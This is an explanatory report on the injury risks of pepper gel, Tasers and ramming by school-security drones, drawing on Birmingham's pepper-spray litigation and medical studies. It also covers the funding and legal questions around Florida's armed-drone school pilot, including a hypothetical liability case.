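If a drone crew picks the wrong pupil, the harm depends on the weapon. Most people recover from pepper spray within hours, but a drone that rams a child at full speed could cause a fatal head injury. There is little evidence on how any of these weapons affect children, because researchers have mostly studied adults at protests and arrests. The best-documented use in schools was in Birmingham, Alabama, where police officers pepper-sprayed about 200 high-school pupils, almost none of whom had a weapon.

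### Pepper spray in Birmingham's high schools

Police officers in Birmingham's eight high schools sprayed 199 pupils in 110 incidents between 2006 and 2014, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015). The schools had 16 officers for some 7,000 to 8,000 pupils. The officers carried Freeze +P, which mixes pepper extract with CS, the usual chemical in tear gas. A pupil had brought a weapon in only one incident. It was a box cutter, and the officer took it from her before spraying her for trying to attack someone. The Southern Poverty Law Center, which represented the pupils, had claimed a higher total of about 300 over five years (SPLC, 2015).

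Eight pupils took part in the lawsuit, J.W. v. Birmingham Board of Education. One of them, K.B., was 15 and five months pregnant. She was crying and cursing because a boy had followed her through the school, insulting her. An officer handcuffed her, told her to calm down and, when she didn't, sprayed her in the face without warning. B.J., who was 16, had tried to stop an assistant principal from taking a friend's phone. An officer sprayed him after he had stopped resisting, while two men were holding him against a locker. Other pupils had behaved more dangerously. One hit an officer with her book bag and ran, and another would not let go of a girl's hair during a fight in the cafeteria.

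In the cafeteria, most of the spray hit the coach who was pulling the fighting girl away. Another pupil, P.S., was standing outdoors near her sister when the wind blew the spray into her face. J.W. was in a crowd watching a fight when an officer sprayed the crowd, and he coughed for the rest of the day. An appeals court later put the number of pupils exposed, deliberately or not, at 1,250. If both counts are right, the spray reached about five other pupils for every one the officers reported spraying. Gel would probably reach fewer bystanders, but in a crowded corridor there are more people it could hit.

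The officers did very little for the pupils afterwards. The spray's manufacturer advises flushing the eyes with plenty of water, washing the skin, removing contaminated clothes and facing moving air. The schools had showers, sinks and eye-wash stations, but the officers mostly just called paramedics, who asked a few questions and left. Paramedics told two of the girls that water would make the burning worse. Three officers drove pupils away with the car windows closed. B.D., a 106-pound girl, had swollen eyes for three or four days and welts on her face for a week and a half.

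Washing would be harder during a shooting. A pupil with gel in her eyes might have to stay behind a locked door until police had cleared the building, which took 82 minutes during the hoax at Chattanooga. A school that installs these drones should therefore keep water and clean clothes in its classrooms and teach staff how to use them.

### What the courts decided

Judge Abdul Kallon ruled in September 2015 that the officers had used excessive force when they sprayed K.B. and B.J., because both were restrained and threatening nobody. He accepted that officers may spray pupils who fight, flee or resist arrest. He also ruled that the officers' failure to wash the six pupils they had sprayed directly was itself excessive force. He awarded $5,000 for each violation.

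Judge Kallon traced both problems to police policy. The policy let officers respond to resistance with force one or two levels higher, so they could spray a pupil who merely refused an order. According to The Day's *Judge*, police lawyers argued that officers may use force more freely on pupils than on the general public because schools need to be safe. Kallon rejected this argument. He also wrote that speed and convenience do not make force reasonable, which matters for any weapon sellers promote as fast.

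In *J W v. Birmingham Bd. of Educ* (2018), the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit overturned most of the pupils' victory. The judges agreed that the officers could have done more to wash the pupils, but gave the officers immunity because no earlier ruling had clearly required them to do more in such circumstances. The judges also noted that paramedics had seen the pupils and chosen not to treat them. The case ended in December 2018 with $5,000 each for K.B. and B.J. and nothing for the others, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *J.W. v. Roper*.

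The appeals court also refused to order changes on behalf of all pupils, because it considered the risk to any one of them too small. It divided the 1,250 pupils exposed to the spray by the 70,676 enrolled over eight years and got 1.77 per cent. In Cetient's *J W v. Birmingham Bd. of Educ*, a dissenting judge replied that inadequate washing would inevitably continue because officers would keep using the spray.

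The 1.77 per cent figure probably understates a pupil's risk of exposure. The schools had 7,000 to 8,000 pupils at a time, so they could hardly have taught 70,676 different pupils in eight years. That total seems to add up each year's enrolment, which would count most pupils several times. If so, 1.77 per cent is the risk per year, and a pupil who attends for four years has about a 7 per cent chance of exposure, or one in 14. The court might still have reached the same decision, but that is a high risk for parents to accept.

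Immunity does not protect every school officer. Education Week's *New Court Ruling Allows Former School Resource Officer to Be Sued* (2022) reported that in 2022 the same court allowed a seventh-grader in Kissimmee, Florida, to sue an officer for excessive force. Such decisions are relatively rare. The court's rulings apply in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so they cover most of the schools that have or plan to have Campus Guardian Angel's drones.

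### Pepper spray and gel

The largest body of evidence on chemical irritants is *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed 31 studies from 11 countries covering 5,131 injured people. Two died, but 58 suffered permanent disability. Neither death involved pepper spray. One man died after police in Bahrain fired CS tear gas inside his home, and a tear-gas projectile contributed to a fatal head injury in Nepal.

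About 6 per cent of the injuries from pepper extract were severe, meaning they needed professional care, compared with 28 per cent of those from CS tear gas. These are shares of recorded injuries, so they do not give the risk to a person who is sprayed. They also depend heavily on one American poison-control system, which recorded 3,671 of the injured people. None of its patients died or had a permanent disability, but many had probably received less spray than a pupil whom an officer sprays in the face at close range.

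The patients ranged from three months to 94 years old, with an average age of nearly 26. Haar and colleagues did not report separate injury rates for children, but they cited research showing that children are more vulnerable to severe injury from toxic chemicals. There are good physical reasons to expect this.

A child's airway is narrower than an adult's, so the same amount of swelling blocks more of it. When air flows smoothly, resistance is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the airway's width. If the lining swells by one millimetre all round, an adult airway 16 millimetres wide shrinks to 14, and its resistance rises by a factor of (16/14)⁴, or about 1.7. A small child's airway shrinks from eight millimetres to six, and its resistance more than triples. Coughing and panic make the airflow more turbulent, which makes breathing even harder. Teenagers' airways are closer to adult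 size, so this difference matters most in primary schools.

Asthma adds to the danger because an irritant can tighten airways that are already inflamed. If 7 per cent of Deltona's 1,800 pupils have asthma, close to the national rate for children, that is about 126 pupils, and a drone crew could expose any of them without knowing they had it.

Two doctors disagreed about such risks at the Birmingham trial. Michael Cohen testified that chemical spray could worsen asthma or cause a fatal spasm of the larynx, but he relied on isolated cases and had never treated anyone for exposure to it. David Tanen, who testified for the police, had seen no severe complications in 20 years as a Navy doctor. The judge found Tanen more convincing, though he declined to rule on the risk of serious or lasting harm. Tanen's experience is good evidence about healthy adults but weak evidence about an 11-year-old with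 asthma.

Tanen had also treated scratched corneas after spraying, and he testified that 98 or 99 per cent of these heal on their own. A child who rubs her eyes can make the scratches worse. A stream aimed straight at the eye can injure it by force as well as irritation, so a pilot who sprays from very close may do more damage than the chemical alone would.

Enclosed spaces increase the dose of a chemical irritant. In 90 published cases of CS exposure, Dimitroglou, Rachiotis and Hadjichristodoulou (2015), in *Exposure to the Riot Control Agent CS and Potential Health Effects*, linked life-threatening and long-term effects to confined spaces. Haar and colleagues found the same for irritants in general, especially where people could not get out. A classroom in lockdown is this kind of space, because the teacher has locked the door and told the children to stay inside.

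Gel has an advantage indoors because its heavy drops fall instead of hanging in the air, where bystanders could inhale them. Haar and colleagues found that 7.2 per cent of injuries from sprays were severe, compared with 11.6 per cent from grenades and other devices that release an aerosol. But the two groups included different chemicals and settings, and the researchers warned against comparing them directly. Gel also sticks to skin and clothes, so a pupil can spread it from her hands to her eyes or to a friend she is helping. No published study appears to have tested gel sprayed from a moving drone or measured how much of that gel reaches bystanders. If the drones carry pepper balls instead, as some reports suggest, the powder would spread through the room and most of gel's advantage would be lost.

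Fear can cause psychological harm even when the chemical causes little physical harm. Psychiatric evaluations of 117 people hurt in Turkey's 2013 Gezi Park protests found that 27 had post-traumatic stress disorder. They had sought care after a violent confrontation, so the irritant may not have been the cause. In Birmingham, a psychiatric expert said none of the pupils had developed the disorder from the spraying. Judge Kallon could not separate the effects of the spray from those of other painful events in the pupils' lives. It would also be hard to isolate the effects of a drone after a school shooting, when a child might have heard gunfire, lost a friend and been in the drone's path within a few minutes.

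### Tasers

*Conducted electrical weapon (TASER) use against minors* (Alison Gardner and colleagues, 2012), the main study on the subject, found no serious injuries to minors. It examined 2,026 consecutive Taser uses by ten police agencies. One hundred of the people shocked were aged 13 to 17. Twenty of these minors had mild injuries, mostly the small punctures that the probes normally make.

The study could easily have missed an uncommon danger, because finding no serious injuries in 100 minors is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.6 per cent, or about one in 28. The minors were also nearly adult-sized, averaging 16 years old, five feet eight inches and 168 pounds. Gardner said that they resembled older adolescents and adults more than small children, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Tasered Youths Fare as Well as Adults, New Research Says* (2012). Her study therefore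 provides almost no evidence about the risk to a nine-year-old, though it is fairly good evidence about large 16-year-olds.

A Taser delivers roughly the same current to any body, so a child's size affects the risk. A small child has a thinner chest wall, so a probe can end up closer to the heart and expose it to a stronger current. The 2021 systematic review *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* concluded that research had not established whether the weapons were harmful or safe for vulnerable groups. It also reported that autopsies listed the weapon as a cause or contributing factor in 163 of the deaths Reuters collected. Many of those who died had taken drugs, which primary school children are less likely to have done.

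Axon, the Taser's maker, first sold the Taser 10 with darts that flew at about 53 metres a second, then raised the speed to about 62 to get through thicker clothing, according to *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure*, a 2025 study of volunteers. The faster darts carry over a third more energy. The study also associates use from drones with longer shocks, which makes the lack of data on small children more worrying.

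A Taser dart can blind someone if it hits an eye. *Removal of an Embedded Taser Probe in the Glans Penis*, a 2026 case report, says the face, skull and groin are also vulnerable, and cites estimates that 0.25 to 1 per cent of uses are followed by a hospital visit. Those estimates come largely from officers aiming by hand at one person, and a drone pilot firing into a crowd of children might hit faces more often.

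For most children, the fall is probably more dangerous than the Taser's current. A person whose muscles have locked cannot put out a hand to break the fall, and a head that drops 1.4 metres hits the floor at nearly 12 miles per hour. School floors are hard, and a child falling in a corridor could also hit stairs, lockers or drinking fountains. The muscle contraction can also break bones. Tyagi, Gill and Felton (2017), in *Thoracic Compression Fracture as a Result of Taser® Discharge*, describe a 23-year-old man with three fractured vertebrae after a shock, but they knew of only two earlier cases of such trauma since 1995. If the target is a gunman, the contraction could also tighten his finger on the trigger.

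The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, advised officers years ago to avoid using stun guns on small children unless there was no reasonable alternative, according to Youth Today. The same article reported that a policeman in Ozark, Arkansas, used one on a ten-year-old girl who had kicked him while he was taking her to a youth shelter.

### Projectiles and ramming

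Impact weapons have a worse record than pepper spray. Haar's team also reviewed 26 articles on rubber bullets, bean-bag rounds and similar ammunition for *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*. Of the 1,984 people in these articles, 53 died, and 300 of the survivors had permanent disabilities. According to BMJ's *Rubber/plastic bullets used for crowd control can maim and kill* (2017), the disabling injuries were usually to the head and neck, and some caused blindness.

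These figures exaggerate the danger of an average shot, because doctors are more likely to write about people with serious injuries. The patients were mostly young adults, and some of the projectiles were much harder than sponge rounds. More than half of the deaths came from projectiles that penetrated the body, which a blunt drone would be unlikely to do. Blunt injuries caused 23 per cent of the deaths, or about 12, and are the closest comparison to ramming. More recent cases show that blunt rounds can still injure the brain. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* describes a 24-year-old man who was in intensive care with bleeding in and around his brain after a projectile hit him.

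A drone carries considerably more energy than a typical sponge round. The formula for the energy of a moving object is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass in kilograms and v its speed in metres a second. A one-kilogram drone at 60 miles per hour, or 26.8 metres a second, carries ½ × 1 × 26.8², or about 360 joules. A 30-gram sponge round at 80 metres a second carries 96 joules. The heaviest weight reported for Campus Guardian Angel's drones, six pounds or 2.7 kilograms, gives about 980 joules at the same speed, though it probably belongs to an earlier model.

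The Federal Aviation Administration's injury limits for small drones that fly over people are a useful comparison. In one category, an impact may be no more harmful than one from a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules). Another category raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) but restricts more tightly where the drone may fly.

| Drone and speed | Energy carried | Compared with 15 joules | Compared with 34 joules |
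|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg at 30 mph | 90 joules | 6 times | 3 times |
| 1 kg at 60 mph | 360 joules | 24 times | 11 times |
| 6 lb at 30 mph | 245 joules | 16 times | 7 times |
| 6 lb at 60 mph | 980 joules | 66 times | 29 times |

The comparison has two weaknesses. The limits apply to outdoor flight, so a drone inside a school does not break them. They also concern the energy transferred to the person, while the table gives the drone's total energy. A plastic drone that breaks apart or strikes at an angle transfers only some of it. Even so, a one-kilogram drone at 60 miles per hour would have to transfer less than a tenth of its energy to stay within the higher limit, which seems unlikely in a direct hit. A metal lance would increase the danger by concentrating the force on a small area.

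Children's heads are also lighter than adults' bodies, and a blow to the head does more damage than the same blow to a thigh. A drone flying at the height of an adult's chest could hit a child in the head while only searching. Even the lighter model exceeds both limits at 30 miles per hour.

Limiting the drone to about 18 miles per hour until the crew authorises ramming would keep the impact of a one-kilogram model within 34 joules, even if it transferred all its energy. The six-pound model would need a limit of about 11 miles per hour. At 18 miles per hour, a 100-metre flight takes about five seconds longer than at 30. By the earlier estimate for a steady two-minute attack, the delay would give the gunman time to fire roughly another 4 per cent of his shots. To reduce the delay, a designer might allow full speed in corridors that the crew can see are empty.

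### Whether schools would use the weapons for ordinary discipline

Officers in Birmingham used pepper spray for minor misbehaviour as well as dangerous fights. Judge Kallon described nine reports of pupils sprayed for offences such as cursing or refusing to leave a room, and the appeals court counted 11 incidents, a tenth of the 110 in total, in which officers sprayed pupils solely for verbal disobedience. Blad (2015) noted in *Use of Pepper Spray by School Police Violated Constitution, Judge Rules* that many of the other incidents involved resistance or threats that justified the spray. The police averaged about 14 incidents a year, or almost one for each officer.

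Officers used pepper spray partly for convenience. Some told the court that it was easier than physically restraining a pupil, and one considered it safer for small girls because he was so much bigger than they were. His concern has some merit, since a large man can hurt a child while holding her. But Daniel Coulombe, a police chief who testified at the trial, said he had used gentle holds hundreds or thousands of times without injuring anyone.

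Later rules did not reliably change officers' behaviour. In 2012 the police department began requiring officers to consider a person's size, age and weight before using force. But two officers testified that they did not consider size and age when deciding whether to spray, and a third thought the old and new policies were basically the same. This supports the Axon ethics board's fear that agencies would not enforce their safeguards.

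There appears to be no national count of how often school police spray or shock pupils, so nobody can say how typical Birmingham was. Strategies for Youth's *Catch & Stun* (2022) draws on case studies and a database of lawsuits about police use of Tasers on young people. Lawsuits can show that this happens but not how often, because most incidents never reach a court.

The evidence on race and disability is weaker still. Black children bore most of the harm in the Birmingham case, but the school district was predominantly African-American, so the case cannot show whether officers would have sprayed white pupils less often for the same behaviour. Two of the eight pupils in the lawsuit were taking medication for psychiatric conditions when officers sprayed them. Pupils with such conditions may find it harder to calm down on command, but the eight are not a representative sample.

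Birmingham is only indirect evidence of whether a weapon bought to stop shooters spreads to other uses. Police there carried pepper spray as general equipment, with no promise to reserve it for shooters. Casual use of the drones is also much less likely, because they need an alarm and a crew in Austin, while an officer can take a can of spray from his belt in a second. However, the company already accepts a pupil with a knife as a possible target, and schools often use panic alerts for pupils' behaviour. A district that pays every year for drones it never uses may also be tempted to widen the rules.

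The switch that protects against hackers by keeping the gel disabled until a lockdown would also prevent its use in ordinary classroom disturbances. The district should publish a record of every launch and every use of force, including the pupil's age, race, disability and alleged conduct. These records would show any rise in launches for fights or disobedience before such use became normal.

### The comparison with gunshot wounds

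Defenders of these weapons compare them with guns. William Bozeman, who led much of Wake Forest's Taser research, told the medical centre that Tasers were clearly safer than batons, hand-to-hand fighting and firearms. The argument is strong when a pupil is shooting people, because pepper gel or a Taser gives him a much better chance of surviving than a police bullet, and stopping him may save several others. Even ramming him is easy to defend if nothing else would stop him in time.

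A less-lethal weapon can be much safer than a gun, but that comparison is much weaker when nobody has a gun. The weapon can still be far more dangerous than what a sensible adult would have done. At Kenwood, Taki Allen had a bag of Doritos and threatened nobody, so the proper alternative to force was to leave him alone. In Birmingham, the realistic alternatives were usually talking, waiting or holding a pupil's arm.

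A fair comparison also has to count mistakes over many alarms. By the earlier estimate, crews that wrongly used force in 1 per cent of alarms without a shooting would do so nearly four times for every shooting. If each shooting would otherwise wound five people, and the drones reached half of the gunmen and prevented 40 per cent of the wounds in those shootings, they would prevent an average of one gunshot wound per shooting.

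If one child were sprayed with gel in each mistake and 6 per cent of those children were seriously hurt, four mistakes would cause about 0.24 serious injuries. Most of these would be milder than a gunshot wound, so the defenders would have the better argument. If the crews rammed children instead and half of the mistaken impacts caused serious injury, four mistakes would cause two serious injuries for every gunshot wound prevented.

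The assumptions could easily be wrong, particularly the 6 per cent, which comes from a share of recorded injuries rather than a rate among sprayed children. But on these numbers, for ramming to cause as few serious injuries as spraying, crews would have to make mistakes about one-eighth as often.

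## Florida's pilot and the law on armed drones

Florida paid for armed drones in schools through its annual budget, but does not appear to have passed a law setting out when a company may use force on a pupil. Its main drone law deals with surveillance, while another Florida law seems to forbid the drones' pepper gel. Federal law bans drones that carry a "dangerous weapon", but aviation rules barely apply indoors. If a pilot in Texas sprayed the wrong pupil in Florida, the pupil's chance of compensation would depend on several legal questions that no court has answered.

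### How Florida paid for the pilot

Mithril Defense requested the money. The Florida Senate's *Local Funding Initiative Request* (2025), a form dated 26 February 2025, lists Justin Marston as the requester of $557,000, Mithril Defense as the recipient, and Senator Danny Burgess as the sponsor. Lawmakers included that amount in the 2025–26 budget.

The largest item was $350,000 for 20 boxes of drones, travel and changes to the schools' computer networks. Twenty boxes would hold 60 drones, which would cost about $180,000 at the $3,000 each reported in *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025). Deltona alone has 13 boxes, so the original plan would leave seven for the other two schools. The company has since said that each school gets 30 to 60 drones, according to *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops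 $1M* (News4JAX, 2026). It must therefore be supplying more than it budgeted for, or describing schools it has not finished equipping.

On 17 November 2025 the state announced that Broward, Leon and Volusia counties would take part. It chose them for their readiness and interest, according to Central Florida Lifestyle's *Florida to Test Armed Safety Drones in Schools*. The Florida Department of Education said the drones would distract gunmen and send live video to police, but did not mention that they could also hurt people with pepper spray or by ramming them. Marston described both capabilities to Prieur, who reported them the same day.

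Kennedy's *Florida pilot program will use drones to combat school violence* (2025) reported that the pilot's results would help determine whether the drones went statewide. But lawmakers added $564,500 in the 2026–27 budget before Deltona had begun using the system. WSVN's *Drone program expands to new Florida districts, aims to improve response times* (2026) reported that they had authorised three more districts. The education department had not told News4JAX whether the money would go to new districts or existing ones. On its original form, the company had answered "No" when asked whether it was likely to request money in future years.

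No legal requirement to evaluate the pilot appears to be public. The planned review of incidents, response times and opinions comes from the company's own request, which set aside $36,000 for "market research and business development teams" to assess whether the pilot worked. A business-development team is a poor choice for this job because its purpose is to win more customers. Another $25,000 was for technical improvements "required to attain success in showing benefits", which suggests the company expected to change the drones during the test.

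Florida has demanded more from a trial of ways to restrict pupils' phones, which is cheaper and much less dangerous than the drone pilot. The same year's budget gave the phone trial $356,046 and required a report on the results to the governor and legislature by 1 September 2026, according to Arrow Group's *Pre-K-12 Education Appropriations Prior Year Comparison* (2026).

Marston told News4JAX that the company was working with the University of Florida on an independent study of how much faster drones reach a gunman than officers do. The study would be useful, but speed is the easiest part of the company's case to prove, and testing speed alone would not measure how often the crew confronts the wrong person.

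### Georgia, Colorado and federal grants

Demir (2026) reports in *US states test drones to respond to school shootings* that Georgia also used its budget, approving $550,000 for one-year pilots in five high schools. Marston said the state went from first conversations to funding in "maybe 120 days", according to the same article. Demir had reported the approval by 3 May, while Police1 dates the appropriation to July. The later date may refer to the start of Georgia's financial year.

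Demir puts the cost at about $8 per pupil, which cannot be the yearly cost to the state. If the five schools have 1,500 pupils each, $550,000 comes to $73 per pupil. Florida's first grant comes to about $103 per pupil for three schools the size of Deltona. The $8 could be a monthly price, which would make $96 a year.

Matt Dubnik, who chairs the education budget subcommittee in Georgia's House, said in The Spokesman-Review's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* that the drones could protect schools that have no resource officer. These schools have the most to gain from a fast response, but they also lack one of the people the crew relies on to confirm an alarm. Georgia plans to test the drones in schools with and without officers. If it measures verification as well as speed, it could find out how much the lack of an officer matters.

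Dubnik also pointed out that hundreds of legislators had voted for the budget that contained the pilot. Their votes are weak evidence of support for the drones, because a legislator who opposed them would have had to reject the whole budget over a tiny item.

In Colorado, John Adams Academy chose the drones itself and is paying for them without state money. A charter school can do this without a legislative vote, so a state that wants rules for armed drones cannot rely on attaching conditions to grants.

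The House Appropriations Committee said in May 2026 that the Justice Department should let schools spend certain safety grants on American-made, non-lethal drones, Blad reported. These grants currently exclude drones in general. The committee's statement accompanied a proposed spending bill and did not itself change the law.

### Florida's own drone laws

*Searches and seizure using a drone* (2025), section 934.50 of the Florida Statutes, is the state's main limit on drones and concerns what they record. Its definition of a drone includes aircraft that can carry "a lethal or nonlethal payload", but the section sets no rules for using that payload. None of its exceptions mentions schools.

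The section bars police from using a drone to gather evidence or other information unless an exception applies. The exception most likely to cover the pilot allows police to use one when they reasonably suspect that swift action is necessary to prevent imminent danger to life. A report of a gunman would usually meet that standard, even if it later proved false. Neither the state nor the company appears to have said which exception it relies on.

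Mithril could argue that it needs no exception, since it is a private company and the ban applies to public agencies. That argument weakens once deputies direct the drones or use their video. The section also restricts surveillance by private persons, but only on privately owned property, so it gives little protection to pupils at a public school such as Deltona.

Public bodies in Florida may acquire drones only from state-approved manufacturers, and the drones must meet security standards. Marston described his system to Prieur as a "managed service" that the company flies from its own office. A school district might therefore claim that it neither acquires nor uses a drone. If that claim succeeded, the security rules could fail to cover an armed drone used around pupils, even though they apply to a camera drone used to inspect the school's roof.

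A different statute, section 330.411, is a more serious obstacle. It bars anyone from possessing or operating a drone with an attached weapon. Florida's firearms law, which supplies the definition of a weapon, includes any "chemical weapon or device". It exempts self-defence sprays only if they hold no more than two ounces, are carried solely for lawful self-defence, and are designed to be carried on or about the person. A gel cartridge on a drone might be small enough, but nobody carries it on their body. On a plain reading, a drone carrying pepper gel seems to break this law.

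Florida's constitution bars appropriation bills from covering other subjects, and the state's Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Firestone* (1980) that such a bill cannot change existing law on those subjects. This weakens any argument by the company that lawmakers must have meant to allow the drones when they paid for them. Lawmakers can change existing law temporarily through a companion bill. In 2025 they used one to change section 934.50 for a grant programme that replaces emergency services' drones, but they added no exception for armed drones in schools.

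The state may have decided whether the weapon is legal without publishing its answer. It should publish one before more schools install the gel, so that drone pilots' employers do not have to guess.

### The federal ban and the indoor gap

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 bans operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without the FAA's authorisation. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. The act uses the criminal law definition of a dangerous weapon, which covers anything used to cause, or readily capable of causing, death or serious bodily injury.

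Pepper gel is a borderline case. Most people recover within hours, which suggests that it falls outside the definition. However, federal criminal law elsewhere counts "extreme physical pain" as serious bodily injury, and pepper extract can cause that. In *United States v. Neill* (1999), a federal appeals court treated pepper spray as a dangerous weapon when it upheld a bank robber's longer sentence. The court was applying sentencing guidelines with a similar definition, so the decision is helpful but does not settle the question for drones. The FAA gave guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers as examples in its 2019 public warning about armed drones, but did not mention pepper spray.

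Ramming fits the definition of a dangerous weapon better, because a drone at 60 miles per hour can cause a serious injury. Marston told Prieur that the impact is like a blow from a baseball bat, and told The Colorado Sun that a gunman would be "in extreme pain". A prosecutor could use these descriptions against the company. The company could still argue that a drone which is itself the weapon is not "equipped or armed" with one. That argument would not apply if a pilot rammed somebody with a drone fitted with a metal lance for breaking windows.

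These federal rules may matter little inside a school. The FAA, which manages the national airspace, has said it does not regulate indoor drone flights. Section 363 contains no exception for buildings, so someone could argue that it applies indoors, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

The legal position changes when a drone goes outside. FAA rules normally require a pilot to keep the drone in sight, which a pilot 1,000 miles away cannot do, so the company would need a waiver and might also need permission for its weapons. A drone might have to go outside because many Florida schools have open-air walkways between their buildings, and a gunman can walk out of a door. During its August demonstration at John Adams Academy, the company flew a drone over an outdoor basketball court. Reports do not say whether that drone carried gel or what permission the company had.

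A crew should know before an attack whether it may follow a gunman outdoors. If it may not, the drones will stop at the door. If the company plans to follow him anyway and pay the fine, parents and police should know that too.

### How other states treat armed drones

North Dakota's 2015 drone law gave police no new power, although the state became known as the first to allow less-lethal weapons on police drones. Representative Rick Becker introduced a bill to ban all weapons on police drones, but lawmakers narrowed the ban to lethal weapons after a police association lobbied against the bill. Tasers and pepper spray remained legal because the ban did not cover them, and the law sets no conditions on their use. A state that bans only lethal weapons may leave schools with no rules for the weapons they are most likely to buy.

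Other states have gone further. Nevada makes it a felony for anyone to weaponise a drone. Vermont bans equipping a drone with a dangerous or deadly weapon or firing a projectile from one, which would clearly cover pepper balls but perhaps not a stream of gel. Virginia's ban applies to police and other enforcement agencies, and covers helping someone else use a weaponised drone. A Virginia deputy who gave a private crew permission to spray might therefore break the law, although the ban is mainly aimed at agencies rather than private crews.

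Legislatures should specify which weapons and which operators a law covers, because a rule for police may not cover a private company, and a rule for deadly weapons may not cover less-lethal ones such as gel. Louisiana has passed a law for a pilot in four schools, but copying Florida's funding without writing rules on the use of force would leave the same gaps.

### A pilot in Texas sprays the wrong pupil in Florida

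In a hypothetical case, a camera at a Florida high school flags a gun, and a teacher who has heard shots presses her panic button. The gunman is in one corridor, but in another a drone crew in Austin sees a 15-year-old run out of a classroom with a black phone in his hand. A deputy has not answered the crew's request for permission, so the company's commander tells the pilot to spray the boy. The gel triggers an asthma attack, and he spends three days in hospital.

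Florida courts could probably hear the case, because the company does business there and the boy was hurt there. They would usually apply Florida injury law, even though the pilot pressed the trigger in Texas.

The boy could claim that the drone's pilot used excessive force in violation of the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. He would first have to show that the pilot acted with state authority. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a private doctor treating prisoners under contract acted with that authority. The boy could argue that a crew paid by the state to confront suspects in a public school is similar. The pilot could answer that any private person may defend others from a gunman. The boy's argument would be stronger if the deputy had approved the spray, so acting without police permission may also make a crew harder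 to sue under the Constitution.

If the boy passed that test, the court would apply *Graham v. Connor* (1989) and decide whether the force was reasonable from the perspective of an officer on the scene, considering the seriousness of the crime, the immediate threat, and whether the person was resisting or fleeing. A reasonable mistake would not make the force unlawful, so shots, an alarm and a dark object in a running boy's hand would all help the pilot's defense.

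But the pilot was not on the scene and was in no danger. The boy's lawyer could say that a remote pilot should take another second to look, or move the drone to get a better view, because only the drone was at risk. The pilot would reply that other children were at risk during that second. Both points are sound, and no court has decided how *Graham* applies to a remote pilot of a school drone.

The boy would have a much weaker constitutional claim if the pilot had aimed at the gunman and hit the boy by accident. Courts generally find a seizure only when an officer meant to use force on the person who was hit. A bystander, such as a pupil standing behind the target, usually has to rely on the right to due process, and in a fast-moving emergency may have to prove that the officer intended to cause harm.

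Qualified immunity, which protected most of the Birmingham officers, might not protect a drone pilot. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court denied it to guards at a privately run prison, partly because the company worked for profit with little direct government supervision. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court allowed it for a private lawyer whom a city had hired for an investigation. A drone crew that works for a profit-making company and makes its own decisions about using force looks more like the prison guards.

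The boy could also sue under Florida law for battery, meaning unlawful physical contact, or for negligence in identifying him. Florida excuses the use of force by people who reasonably believe it is necessary to defend someone else from an imminent attack, and can also protect them from a civil suit. The pilot would again argue that the mistake was reasonable.

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the company, Mithril, would be the obvious target of a negligence claim. The boy could also blame its training, staffing or equipment. Blurred or delayed video might support a claim that the drone was defective.

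In a constitutional claim, an employer is not liable merely because its employee broke the law. The federal courts that cover Florida treat a contractor doing public work much like a city, and ask whether its policy or custom caused the harm. Mithril's decision not to wait for police approval in an emergency could be such a policy. The boy would still have to show that waiting would have prevented the mistake, and a deputy who saw the same blurred picture might have given approval.

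The sheriff's office did not fly the drone, and in this example its deputy did not approve anything. A claim against the office would need something more, such as a policy of letting the company decide or a known failure in training. A deputy who had wrongly said over the radio that the boy was the gunman might face an excessive-force claim but could ask for qualified immunity.

**The school board.** Schools have a duty to supervise pupils with reasonable care. Florida protects public bodies from suits over broad policy choices, so the board might be immune from a suit over its decision to buy drones. It would be more exposed if it had carried out the policy carelessly, for example by failing to give the crew an accurate map or to pass on a message that the camera alert was false.

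The camera company could be liable if it sold a defective detector or made false promises about its accuracy. The company would argue that the teacher and the crew made their own decisions after the alert. The boy's lawyer would answer that the company sold the system so that people would act on its alerts. The company's liability could depend on whether the crew relied on the alert or on the shots that the teacher heard.

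The contracts could shift the cost among these organisations. Mithril might have promised to pay the school board's losses, or the vendor might have limited what the school could recover for a wrong alert. Such clauses do not normally remove the claim of a pupil who never signed them, but they can determine whether an insurer pays. The Florida contracts do not appear to be public.

The company's legal status is especially important under Florida's rules on damages. Each negligent party generally pays only its own share of the loss. Florida has long capped payments by public bodies at $200,000 per person and $300,000 per incident, unless the legislature passes a special bill to pay more. In 2020, the state's Supreme Court treated the whole Parkland shooting as one incident under the cap, so several pupils injured in one incident might have to share $300,000.

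Suppose the boy wins only on negligence, his losses are $1 million, and a jury assigns half the fault to Mithril, 30 per cent to the school board and 20 per cent to the vendor. Mithril would pay $500,000 and the vendor $200,000. The board's share would be $300,000, but the cap would reduce it to $200,000. The boy would receive $900,000.

Mithril might instead claim to be the school board's agent. Florida protects public agents from personal liability for ordinary negligence, and in *Stoll v. Noel* (1997) its Supreme Court extended this protection to private doctors whose work the state had the right to control. If Mithril won that argument, the board would be responsible for 80 per cent of the fault but would still pay no more than $200,000. With the vendor's share, the boy would receive $400,000, less than half of what he would receive if the argument failed.

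A company that decides on force without waiting for the police would have difficulty proving that a public body controls its work. Firmer district control of the pilots would probably make pupils safer, but it may also reduce what an injured pupil can collect. The contract should therefore require the company to carry enough insurance and to give up any claim to immunity.

### What the United Nations recommends

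The United Nations human rights office's 2020 *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* is a useful standard because it covers the weapons themselves, and Florida's drone laws set almost no conditions on those. The guidance does not bind Florida, and it addresses police work more directly than a private company's drones.

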